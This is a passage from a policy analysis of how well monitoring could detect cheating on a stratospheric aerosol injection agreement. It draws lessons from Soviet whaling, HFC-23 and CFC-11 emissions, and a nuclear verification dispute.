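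Suppose states commit 100 secret breaches that each last ten years and leave no evidence afterwards. Half are easy to detect, with an annual detection probability (p) of 0.5, and half are hard, with a p of 0.01. Monitors will find nearly all of the easy ones but only about five of the hard ones, leaving about 45 breaches unknown. The average time to detection in the 55 known cases is 2.3 years, which suggests a p of about 0.44, but the true average p across all 100 breaches is 0.255.

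The bias can also work in the opposite direction, making monitoring look less effective than it was. Long, dramatic failures such as Soviet whaling attract researchers, while a small breach that inspectors caught and settled quietly may leave no public record. The cases also leave out states that considered cheating but decided against it because they expected to be caught. Four cases chosen for their interest cannot show which bias is larger.

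GAO acknowledges the same limit, noting that nobody can know the full extent of unreported weather modification. Its comparison with state websites found activities that operators had disclosed elsewhere, but would have missed any they had kept secret. Random audits like those in the Danish tax study would avoid the problem, because auditors choose whom to examine before they know who has cheated.

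For long-lived gases, atmospheric measurements offer another partial solution because they include everyone's emissions, even those of unidentified violators. Reported HFC-23 emissions closely matched these measurements from 1995 to 2014, which limits how much anyone could have hidden in those years. The measurements can show total emissions but not how many states cheated.

### What carries over to aerosol injection

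The HFC-23 case is the closest match for a joint SAI programme, because in both cases the parties can compare the sum of their reports with a measured total. The comparison would be less powerful for aerosols, because less evidence would accumulate. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years, and HFC-23 stays for much longer. After five years of steady illegal releases, the atmosphere would hold about 4.8 years' worth of CFC-11 but only one to two years' worth of sulphate droplets.

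The gap in the HFC-23 case was also very large, at 80% to 90% of all emissions, and the parties still have not explained it. In the earlier example of a five-member joint programme, the excess was only 4%. States that have tolerated the larger discrepancy for years seem unlikely to act firmly on the smaller one unless they can measure releases at each base.

Stations downwind of China could locate a source because pollution near the ground arrives in distinct plumes, unlike aerosols that have mixed through the stratosphere. But a large SAI programme would need airbases, which nobody could hide the way a foam company can hide its use of CFC-11 inside an ordinary building.

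Soviet whaling suggests that states should watch for spare capacity. The Soviet Union's four fleets were far more than it needed for its declared catch, and other states could count the ships. If a member with a quota of a million tonnes bought 320 of Iris Aero's planes instead of the 267 it needed, it could lift 1.2 million tonnes. A limit on aircraft would let other members detect that excess before the first illegal flight. The 18-year delay over observers also suggests that states should agree on inspections before any of them has a fleet to protect, since a member that is already cheating has a strong reason to obstruct them.

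The encouraging outcome of the CFC-11 case probably applies only partly to climate intervention. It might apply to a company that sold cooling without its government's approval, because the government would lose little by shutting the company down. But a programme large enough to change the climate would almost certainly need a government's support. That government would already have weighed the risk of exposure, so publicity alone would be less likely to stop the programme.

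The nuclear dispute is a better guide to small experiments. A release of a few tonnes could fall near the limit of detection, where states can neither prove nor disprove an accusation. A state that already wanted to leave the agreement could use such an event as a pretext. Not counting releases below a set amount as breaches would reduce this risk, provided monitors could reliably detect larger ones.
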